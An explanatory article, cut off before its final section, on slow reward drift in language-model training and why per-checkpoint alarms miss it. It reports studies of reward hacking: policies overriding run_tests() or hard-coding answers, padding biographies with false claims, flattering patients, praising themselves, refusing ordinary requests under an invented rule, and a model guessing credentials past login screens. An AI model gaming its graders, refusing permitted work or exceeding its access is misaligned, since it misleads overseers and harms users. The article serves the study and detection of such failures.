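# Slow reward drift that stays below per-checkpoint alarm thresholds

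## What is slow reward drift, and how do developers check for it?

Slow reward drift is a failure in AI training in which a model moves away from what people want from it while its automated score keeps rising. Each step is too small for any single test to flag, but the steps can add up to a large change over a long run.

The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The reward can be exact when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. But no program can check whether an essay is good or advice is sound, and having people score every output of a long run would cost too much. Developers therefore train on a *proxy reward*, an automated score that stands in for what people want.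 It often comes from a *judge*, a second language model that reads the prompt and the output, usually with a list of criteria, and returns a number. Developers train an older kind of judge, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it outputs a score directly.

Developers periodically save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, and test it. They can notice drift before training ends only if it shows up in these tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours, and tested checkpoints along the way. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) used much smaller models and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the most aggressive runs.

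### The reward gap

Let J(t) be the judge's average score on a sample of outputs from checkpoint t, and H(t) the average score that people give the same outputs. The *reward gap* is the difference:

G(t) = J(t) − H(t)

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a collection of evaluation failures from the field, includes a codebase that an LLM judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2. It also includes an error in the other direction, in which the judge failed an agent for not flagging stray punctuation. A human reviewer found that the judge had ranked a typo above a three-year commercial lock-in. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so an average gap near zero between judge and human scores does not prove that the judge is accurate.

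A large gap is harmful when the judge overrates some outputs more than others, because training then makes those outputs more common and the gap grows. Overrating every output equally does no harm in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. The policy produces several outputs for each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, so an extra point on every output has no effect on what the policy learns.

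Slow drift is growth of that kind in steps smaller than the *alarm threshold*, the size of change that sets off a developer's check. If the threshold is θ, G(t) − G(t−1) stays below θ at every checkpoint, while G(t) − G(0) grows past θ.

In an invented example, a judge and a panel of people both score outputs from 0 to 10, and both give the starting policy an average of 6.0. At each checkpoint, the judge's average rises by 0.10 and the panel's by 0.05, so the gap between them grows by 0.05, which is below the per-checkpoint alarm threshold of 0.3. After 20 checkpoints, the judge's average is 8.0 and the panel's is 7.0. The gap is now 1.0, more than three times the threshold.

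In this case, people still prefer the final policy to the first one, so slow drift is broader than reward hacking as defined in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines hacking as growth in the part of the score that comes from the judge's biases while true quality stands still or falls.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

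A developer who watches only the judge's average would see the same rise from 6.0 to 8.0 whether people rated the final policy 8.0 or 5.0. Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum of true quality, bias and noise, and the reward curve tracks only that sum. To separate these parts, they deliberately added a known bias. One judge scored each output normally, a second checked for a chosen feature such as self-praise, and each output with the feature received a bonus of 0.5. The average gap between the biased and clean rewards is therefore half the share of outputs with the feature, or 0.2 if 40% of them have it. Outside such an experiment, nobody knows the bias in advance, and the clean judge is only a substitute for human raters.

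A rising reward remains ambiguous even when it is measured on new prompts. The main check in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) was the reward on prompts held out from training, which rose together with the training reward. This is good evidence that the policy had not just memorised the training prompts. But the same judge scored both sets, and a policy that has learned to exploit flaws in the judge's scoring will do so on new prompts as well. The paper acknowledges that it had not yet measured how closely its judge agreed with people.

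The classic measurement of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates the use of chat models as judges. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve R(d) = d(α − β log d), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs is from that of the starting model. They interpreted the gap between the proxy and gold scores as the extent to which the policy exploits the proxy.

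*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation in the strict sense as the regime where more proxy reward means less true reward. This regime begins only after the gold score peaks. The gap between the two scores is already growing at the peak, because the gold score is flat while the proxy score is still climbing. A developer who waits for human scores to fall has therefore missed the early part of the drift.

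### The policy, the judge and the human standard

In the invented example, only the policy changes. The judge's weights are the same at the twentieth checkpoint as at the first, and the gap grows because the judge overrates a growing share of the outputs. In real projects, the judge and the people can change too.

Judges change when developers upgrade them or when a hosting company alters them without notice. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect by having successive versions of a judge score identical research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. An update of Mistral-Small had a worse effect than a shift in the average, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing a different and fitting justification for each.

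The human standard is harder to keep constant. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They found that voters became harder to satisfy. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Voters' choice of the better answer showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

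Evidence from experts is weaker. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which is within the range expected by chance. Individual ratings were only moderately repeatable, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. This looks more like noise than a change in standards. Graders can also change their minds because of what they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants added new criteria when they saw new types of bad output, which the paper calls criteria drift. A policy that has found a new way to exploit the reward will produce outputs of this kind.

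This matters more when the time between measurements is longer. At the Arena rate, the human standard would move by about 0.3 percentage points during a five-day training run, which is negligible, but by about 20 points over a year of successive models.

### Frozen judge, anchor set, human audit

Developers have three main tools for telling these movements apart, and two of them are easy to confuse. A *frozen judge* is an unchanged copy of an earlier judge that scores the outputs of later checkpoints. An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge scores repeatedly.

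Because a frozen judge stays the same, any change in its average score on the same prompts comes from the policy or from sampling noise. Suppose a team upgrades its judge mid-run and the reward jumps from 7.0 to 7.4. If the frozen copy still gives those outputs 7.0, the extra 0.4 came from the upgrade. However, a frozen copy cannot reveal a flaw that it shares with the training judge. In the invented example, where the judge never changes, a frozen copy would reproduce the reward curve.

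An unchanged judge of a different make can do better, but it can also be fooled. Liu and colleagues trained policies on small judges and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score the checkpoints as a fixed gold standard. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies reached the maximum reward of 9 while their gold scores ended in a steep decline, which exposed the exploitation. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores rose too, but the outputs showed that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and append a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which may explain why the same trick worked on both. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred this policy's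 answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test.

Anchor sets are designed not to respond to changes in the policy. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) states this formally. The items and their human labels are fixed before monitoring starts, so only a change in the judge can shift the difference between its scores and the labels. Li used this to attribute alarms to the judge or to the product under test. Suppose people once gave 200 stored answers an average of 6.0, and the judge's average on them was 6.1 in January and 6.5 in March. The judge has become 0.4 points more lenient, whatever the policy has done. For the same reason, a flat anchor reading doesn't rule out exploitation. In the invented 20-checkpoint example, the reading would stay flat throughout as the gap grew to 1.0.

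The choice of anchor items also affects the measured drift. Zhang and Yang found that a new version of the judge Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchor items but by only 0.11 on a broader pool, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In a *human audit*, people score a sample of a checkpoint's outputs. Of the three checks, only this one supplies H(t), which is needed to measure the reward gap. At the twentieth checkpoint in the example, an audit would give a human score of 7.0, compared with the judge's 8.0. However, the human average can fall because the panel has become stricter or because the policy has become worse. A team can distinguish between these causes by including some old outputs in each audit, much as Zhang and colleagues repeated one idea in both rounds of their study.

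| What changes | Frozen judge on new outputs | Current judge on the anchor set | Human audit of new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits the judge | Rises too, if it shares the flaw | No change | Human scores lag behind the judge's, or fall |
| The judge becomes more lenient | No change | Rises above the human labels | Human scores hold, and the gap widens |
| People become stricter | No change | No change | Human scores fall, and the gap widens |

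Reading outputs can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. Manual review early in the run found that training was favouring attempts in which the model guessed common credentials or took more drastic steps to get past the screen. A later audit found that around half of the company's computer-use environments either encouraged such shortcuts or made them easy to take.

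### The alarm rule and its three choices

Most routine monitoring measures something at each checkpoint, subtracts a baseline, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Li describes the usual form for products already in service, in which a dashboard tracks the rolling mean of a judge's scores and pages the team when that mean drops. To monitor the judge itself, teams commonly run a significance test at the 5% level on the gap between its scores and human labels, and repeat the test with every new observation. Developers have to choose what to measure, which baseline to use and where to set the threshold.

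The natural thing to measure is an average, but averages lose information about individual prompts. Abahana compared neighbouring checkpoints prompt by prompt, counting a case as reward hacking when the proxy reward rose and an outside judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed such cases but the checkpoint averages did not. The models were GPT-2 size and the rule counted even minute changes, so the proportion may not carry over to large systems, but averages can still hide a few prompts that get worse when many others improve.

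A team can use the first checkpoint, the previous one, or an earlier model as its baseline. Anthropic sampled training episodes at every step, had a classifier flag those in which cheating earned reward, and compared the rate with the rates for its earlier models. The same judge model graded all the episodes, so a change of judge can't explain any difference in the rates, but the models' different mixes of training tasks could. If the baseline moves with the policy, the team may miss the total change, a problem called baseline creep.

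The alarm threshold has to be larger than the noise in the measurements. If people score 400 outputs per checkpoint in the invented example, and the difference between the judge's score and the person's has a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured average gap has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 2/√400 = 0.1. The difference between two such measurements then has a standard error of about 0.14. A threshold of 0.3 is roughly twice that, but the true step of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from the noise.

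Gradual change also makes the timing of an alarm depend heavily on the threshold. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation in their runs using 12 pairs of thresholds, each combining a threshold on the reward gap with one on the shortcut's frequency among high-scoring outputs. In a run where self-praise spread quickly, all 12 estimates fell between steps 478 and 492. In the run where the shortcut, a rigid output format, spread most slowly, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

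## Does reward exploitation in language models grow slowly or suddenly?

Both patterns occur, and the kind of flaw in the reward seems to influence which one appears. When a trick earns either the full reward or nothing, it tends to stay rare for a while in experiments and then quickly become dominant. When the reward rises slightly with each small increase in a fault, such as one more invented fact, the fault grows gradually. Nearly all the controlled experiments used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the models companies deploy. The evidence for deployed models comes from two incidents that OpenAI investigated and described publicly.

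Whether growth counts as sudden also depends on how often a developer checks. Suppose the gap in the invented example comes from a single trick that earns an output two undeserved points. If the gap grows by 0.05 per checkpoint, the trick spreads to another 2.5% of outputs each time and reaches half of all outputs at checkpoint 20. To cross the alarm threshold of 0.3 in one step, it would have to spread to another 15% of outputs between neighbouring checkpoints.

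### Breakouts in coding tasks

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems from LeetCode. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of model, problem order and training settings. In 305 runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the model's program. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real tests, and a wrong program could pass. In the other 20 runs, a program only had to pass the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could hard-code the answers. Either trick earned as much reward as a correct solution.

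The researchers define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's outputs exploit the flaw. This definition doesn't capture how quickly exploitation rose. A run that rises steadily to 50% at step 150 has the same onset as one that stays near zero until step 140 and then jumps to 50% by step 150. Deng and colleagues describe something closer to the second pattern, in which an exploit is rare when it first appears and training rapidly amplifies it.

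The quiet period varies in length. Runs averaged about 230 steps, and for the recipe with the lowest learning rate in the main comparison, the quiet period probably lasted for the whole of most runs. Separate groups of runs with that recipe had exactly the same median onset, as expected if exploitation never reached half, because the paper then records the last training step as the onset.

Repeating a training recipe did not reliably reproduce when exploitation began. For eight recipes, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times each, then used the median onset of five runs to predict that of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and it reached 44.5% for the recipe that placed the most exploitable problems at the end of training. Excluding the low-learning-rate recipe, which had zero error, the average rises to about 27%, or 40 steps for an onset at step 150. A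 pilot run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the next run with the same settings will go as long without it.

Some policies that exploited the flaw more often before training took longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate than policies that had rarely exploited it. Sampling more outputs per problem brought the onset forward, presumably because the policy had more chances to find the exploit. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The onset came 96.6% later on average under four new orders designed to delay exploitation than under four ordinary ones.

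They chose those orders with a simulator, also called SimHack, which helps to explain why growth can look sudden. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and anything else. If S(t) is this set of probabilities at step t, the next set is proportional to

α × S(t) + β

Here α strengthens or weakens what the policy already does, and β adds new tendencies, including exploits that spread from other prompts. Both depend on the outputs the policy happened to produce at that step, so chance early in training affects how exploitation grows.

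The full version of the simulator applies this kind of update to the logarithm of the odds of an exploit. A constant push on this logarithm multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. The share of outputs with exploits takes slightly longer to go from 0.1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%. On a chart of percentages, the first stretch looks almost flat and the second looks like a sudden jump, although the push is constant. When the share is 0.1%, a check of 100 outputs would find no exploit about nine times out of ten.

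Real training does not apply a constant force, but the simulator still predicted real runs fairly well. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset in the larger model's runs with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of predictions based on five real runs.

The fault that grew was sometimes rare at the start. In the runs where the policy could pass by satisfying the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to satisfy them were fairly common early on. Plainly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate. A developer who tracked only the most frequent early faults would have missed the hard-coding.

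In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the same run_tests() flaw and trained Qwen3-4B ten times per setting, with the data in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct solutions. On hard problems, of which the model initially solved 20%, all ten unmonitored runs met this criterion. On an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%, six of ten did, and exploitation came about 70 steps later on average.

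The other four runs were probably not just slow, because the rates of exploitation barely changed when the researchers extended the training on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps. They suggest that frequent correct answers compete with the exploit for reinforcement. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the early onset under easy-first training, which leaves the hard problems, with their few correct answers, until late. The two studies are not fully independent, because both trained Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems with the same main flaw.

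### Gradual growth in flattery and invented facts

The policy learned the fault gradually in Wong and colleagues' two other environments. The first used patients' questions from a medical website. The researchers added a leading question to each that suggested a correct diagnosis half the time and a wrong one otherwise. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a physician's reply, and 0.5 points if it was wrong but agreed with the patient.

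The policy already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, and it did so more often by the end of training, when its rate was roughly 23 percentage points above that of policies trained without the half-point reward. It also told patients more often that they were "absolutely right", dwelt on their worries and overstated the severity of their conditions, although it received no direct reward for any of this.

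In the second environment, the policy wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined a judge's quality rating, the share of factual claims that Wikipedia supported, and a detail score equal to the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. It also included a penalty for overly simple prose. The researchers created the flaw by counting the detail score twice.

Suppose a biography makes five claims and Wikipedia supports one of them. A false sixth claim lowers the correctness score from 0.20 to 0.17, but it adds 0.13 to the doubled detail score. The policy can therefore gain a little from each new false claim without first discovering a complete exploit.

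Over ten runs, the average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, or from between four and five claims to more than 14. The share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The checker used only the opening part of each Wikipedia article and counted anything absent from it as unsupported, so both shares probably understate the policy's accuracy, and the drop between them is more informative than either value.

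The total score still rose from 0.96 to 1.46 when the components were weighted equally, as the researchers intended. A team that watched only this total would have seen an improvement while the policy filled its biographies with false dates and invented programmes.

The form of the reward probably explains part of the contrast with coding. Replacing the tests earns no reward until the replacement works, whereas each extra claim in a biography adds reward immediately. The starting point also matters. If the policy already flatters sometimes, training can reinforce flattery from the first step. Some of the contrast may come from measurement, because the coding results count runs that crossed a threshold, while the other results are rates. Gradual growth can also start early. Invented facts appeared so soon that the researchers ended the biography runs at 200 steps instead of 400.

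A policy can also drift in a direction that the reward neither favours nor punishes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on mathematics problems with a lenient checker that looked for a boxed answer and, if there was none, accepted the last number in the text. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. The reward curve could not show this change, because a correct answer earned the same reward with or without a box. A strict checker removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

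### Fast and slow exploitation of one judge

The planted-bias experiments of Wang and colleagues are closer to LLM judging of open-ended work than unit tests and fact counts are, and they include both slow and sudden growth in exploitation. The researchers tried four biases on two tasks, instruction following and health advice, with one bias per run. Exploitation never appeared in two of the eight settings. In the other six, it began between step 68, for blessing phrases in health advice, and step 478, for self-praise in instruction following.

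The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. The measure of association was an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful outputs. Where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1, exploitation began by step 116. Self-praise, with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, and its exploitation began after step 450. With only six runs, the relationship is suggestive at best.

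After onset, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the rigid output format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 made almost no difference to that pace.

This is probably because the format was hard to produce. When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-4B to use it, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A more capable model might therefore exploit the same bias faster, but they did not test one.

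Suppose tricks spread at these speeds in the invented example, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 20 steps. A trick that spreads to another 10% of outputs over 140 steps adds about 0.03 to the gap at each checkpoint. Even a trick that spreads to another 40% over 100 steps, at an even pace, adds only 0.16 per checkpoint, which is below the threshold of 0.3. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, the same growth adds 0.8 at once and sets off the alarm. A check that compares neighbouring checkpoints can therefore miss growth that looks like a surge on a chart of the whole run.

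Wang and colleagues also tested whether automated monitors could identify when exploitation began without access to the planted bias. An AI agent that compared early outputs with late ones found exploitation in all six runs and estimated its onset with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately each missed exploitation in three runs. One of them had access to the proxy reward but found no more cases than the other.

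Exploitation also did measurable harm, although the harm did not show on every benchmark. On the health benchmark, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below both the original model (42.8) and a policy trained with an unbiased reward (47.4). Among the policies trained on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a test of exact instructions, compared with 33.3 for the unbiased one. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher than the unbiased one, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the policy's new habits matched the evaluating model's preferences.

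### Large changes behind small averages

An average can hide abrupt changes. In one example from Abahana's study of very small models, the policy mentioned real tax products, H&R Block and TurboTax, at step 1,000. By step 1,200, it was describing "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which it had made up. The reward model's score rose slightly, from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two outside judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

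Abahana compared 1,920 pairs of answers to 64 prompts, prompt by prompt, and counted 127 pairs as reward hacking because the proxy reward rose while the main outside judge's score fell. When he counted only changes of at least 0.2 points, 86 of these cases remained. The checkpoint averages had shown the same pattern in 4 of 31 comparisons, but none of the four met the 0.2-point threshold. An alarm that ignored changes below 0.2 in the average would therefore have missed every case.

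It is less clear that these changes add up to drift. The opposite pattern, in which the proxy fell and the judge's score rose, occurred almost as often (122 times), and the judges scored each answer only once. Much of the movement may therefore be noise.

Abahana's study is weak evidence that the same prompts keep getting worse. Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts showed the harmful pattern repeatedly, and concludes that failures concentrate on particular prompts. But with 30 comparisons per prompt, about 38 prompts would have two or more cases even if the 127 cases were scattered at random.

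### A case in which the gap stayed flat

Some runs end with no sign of exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a judge that estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. The judge never saw the reference answers. Before training, they calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so that answers it scored 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time, and then left it unchanged.

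Over 100 steps and 25,600 outputs, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, which could be measured because each problem had a known answer. The judge was slightly too strict, and the policy did not learn to make it lenient. Accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. Random rewards produced only 72.8%, so the gain came from the judge's scores rather than from training itself.

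Answers also became longer, from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. Training on the answer key lengthened them almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, so the increase doesn't by itself suggest that the policy exploited a judge's bias toward long answers. An alarm on length would have gone off in both runs, although neither appears to have involved reward exploitation.

The flat gap can't be credited to calibration alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy on a less well calibrated judge, built on the same underlying model and adjusted with the same labels. That judge's scores stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy, so it did not become too generous either. Both judges were much larger than the policy, with about 27 billion parameters to its 1.7 billion, and mathematics leaves less room for persuasion than essays or advice. The run was also short, and four of the six onsets that Wang and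 colleagues measured came after step 100. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each setting only once, and their company built the judge.

When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17. Exploitation would produce a gap in this direction, but the judge accepted a steady 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. The gap more likely came from the calibration data, which mixed easy and hard problems. A single measurement of the gap could not have distinguished this fixed error from drift.

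### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest public case of a small habit growing in deployed models is ChatGPT's use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and staff began to examine its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked them to check "goblin" and "gremlin" too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the overall frequency did not look especially alarming at the time.

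Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a source. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for that playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of all other traffic. An average over all responses would largely dilute this high rate.

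The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which contained the creature words, and the policy produced more of them. Developers then used model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. The next model learned the habit from those examples and could then produce the words even more often.

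OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the words. The company did not report training a comparison model without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase they caused.

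This drift occurred across releases. It resembles slow drift within a single training run in that an automated reward favoured a minor fault, each appearance seemed harmless, and the total kept growing through successive models. The resemblance is loose, though, because nobody measured a reward gap, and a 175% rise after one launch would have set off almost any alarm based on relative change. The rise went unchallenged because people judged the words to be rare and harmless and had not counted them until a colleague suggested it. The account also gives no figures for individual checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the habit grew slowly or suddenly within each training run.

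### GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem that developed much faster. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI reviewed the update in May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy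 in check.

If that explanation is right, one of the changes reduced the protection against the effects of the others, and tests of each change in isolation could not have measured this interaction. OpenAI did test the combined model. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

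As in slow drift, several changes that each passed inspection produced a failure together. But they came in a single update rather than over a long series of checkpoints, and users noticed the result within days. Comparing the new model with the old one on a sycophancy test might well have caught the problem, because the total change was large enough for the public to see. OpenAI lacked the right measurement, and a more sensitive threshold on its existing tests would probably not have made up for that.

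## How do many small steps that each pass a check add up?

Small steps add up to a large change when most of them go the same way, and reinforcement learning tends to push the policy in a consistent direction. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints usually doesn't reveal the change, because each step is much smaller than the sampling error.

### A pass-or-fail version of the example

From here on, the invented example uses pass-or-fail scores instead of a ten-point scale. The judge and a person each score every output as 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and they disagree on a quarter of outputs. The reward gap is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate.

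At the start, the judge passes half of the outputs. People would pass 75% of the outputs the judge passes and 25% of those it fails, so they would also pass half overall, and the gap between the two pass rates is zero. Training then makes the kind of output that the judge passes more common, and the judge's pass rate rises by one percentage point per checkpoint. The 75% and 25% rates stay the same, so people's pass rate rises by only half a point per checkpoint, and the gap reaches 20 points after 40 checkpoints.

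| Checkpoint | Judge's pass rate | Human pass rate | Reward gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 25% |
| 20 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 40 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 25% |

Training favours outputs that the judge passes, including some that should fail. This happens here even though the policy has not learned any trick and the judge has not become less accurate. A team that tracked only how often the judge and people agree would measure the same 75% throughout the run.

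A disagreement rate of a quarter is fairly high. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, the judge and human annotators gave the same yes-or-no label 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports 80.4% agreement on 521 items, though with three possible labels rather than two.

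The gap in the worked example doesn't grow unusually slowly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run on coding problems with two sets of tests, one exploitable and one secure. In that run, the gap between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, compared with half as fast in the worked example. Some of the gap came from honest but faulty programs that the exploitable tests let through.

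The example assumes that the judge's error rate stays constant, which is a simplification. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found that its judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but were lenient on the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of such answers from GPT-5.5. If a judge also becomes more lenient as a policy improves during training, the gap will grow faster than in the example.

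### Forty comparisons that usually find nothing

At each checkpoint, people score 400 fresh outputs. For each output, the judge's score minus the person's is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5 when the gap is zero. The measured gap therefore has a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The standard deviation falls to 0.46 by the end of the run, which has little effect on the standard error.

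Comparing two checkpoints combines the errors of both measurements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for independent samples, which adds the squares of the two standard errors and takes the square root. Here that gives √(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.035. The team raises an alarm when the measured gap has risen since the previous checkpoint by more than three times this standard error, or 0.106.

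If there is no drift, a comparison crosses that threshold by chance about 0.13% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 40 comparisons is about 5%. The true step of 0.005 is a seventh of a standard error, and it raises the chance per comparison to about 0.21%. The chance of any alarm during the run is then about 8%, and most of those alarms would have occurred without drift. The run therefore ends without an alarm about 92% of the time, even though by then the judge passes 20 more outputs in every hundred than people do.

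More data would help, but the amount needed is enormous. To have an even chance of flagging one step, the team needs three standard errors to equal 0.005. The number of outputs per checkpoint is then

n = 3² × 2 × 0.5² / 0.005² = 180,000

People would need 3,000 hours per checkpoint to score these outputs at a minute each. The number of outputs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step would quadruple it. With the lower disagreement rate from *EUDAIMONIA*, the team would still need about 96,000 outputs.

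Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint would further reduce the number of outputs needed. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because part of the variation comes from the questions and cancels when the scores are subtracted. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this, as a way to gain precision without more data. If the judge's errors on a prompt had a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, 90,000 outputs would be enough instead of 180,000.

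Related questions have the opposite effect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming every question was independent. Likewise, scoring ten outputs for each of 40 prompts could give a team much less information than scoring 400 independent outputs.

This problem predates chat models. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, cites earlier work showing that detecting small differences between systems requires an infeasible budget. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a sample-size calculator because standard test sets are often too small to detect the effects that researchers report.

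### Steps in one direction and random steps

After N steps, the total change in the gap is the sum of the individual changes. If every step is +0.005, the total is N × 0.005. If each step is equally likely to be +0.005 or −0.005, most of them cancel, and the typical size of the total is √N × 0.005. After 40 checkpoints, the gap is 0.20 in the first case and typically about 0.03 in the second. Random steps would need 1,600 checkpoints to produce a typical gap of 0.20.

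Real runs probably contain both consistent drift and random variation. Suppose the true change in the gap averages +0.005 per checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap would then shrink at about 40% of checkpoints, and a chart of individual steps would look like noise. Over 40 checkpoints, the consistent part would still add 0.20, compared with a typical 0.13 from the random part. The consistent part overtakes the typical random part after (0.02/0.005)² = 16 checkpoints.

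Sampling errors do not accumulate. Each measurement has an error of about 0.025 regardless of how far the policy has moved, so the difference to detect in a comparison with the first checkpoint would be the full 0.20.

### Why training keeps pushing the same way

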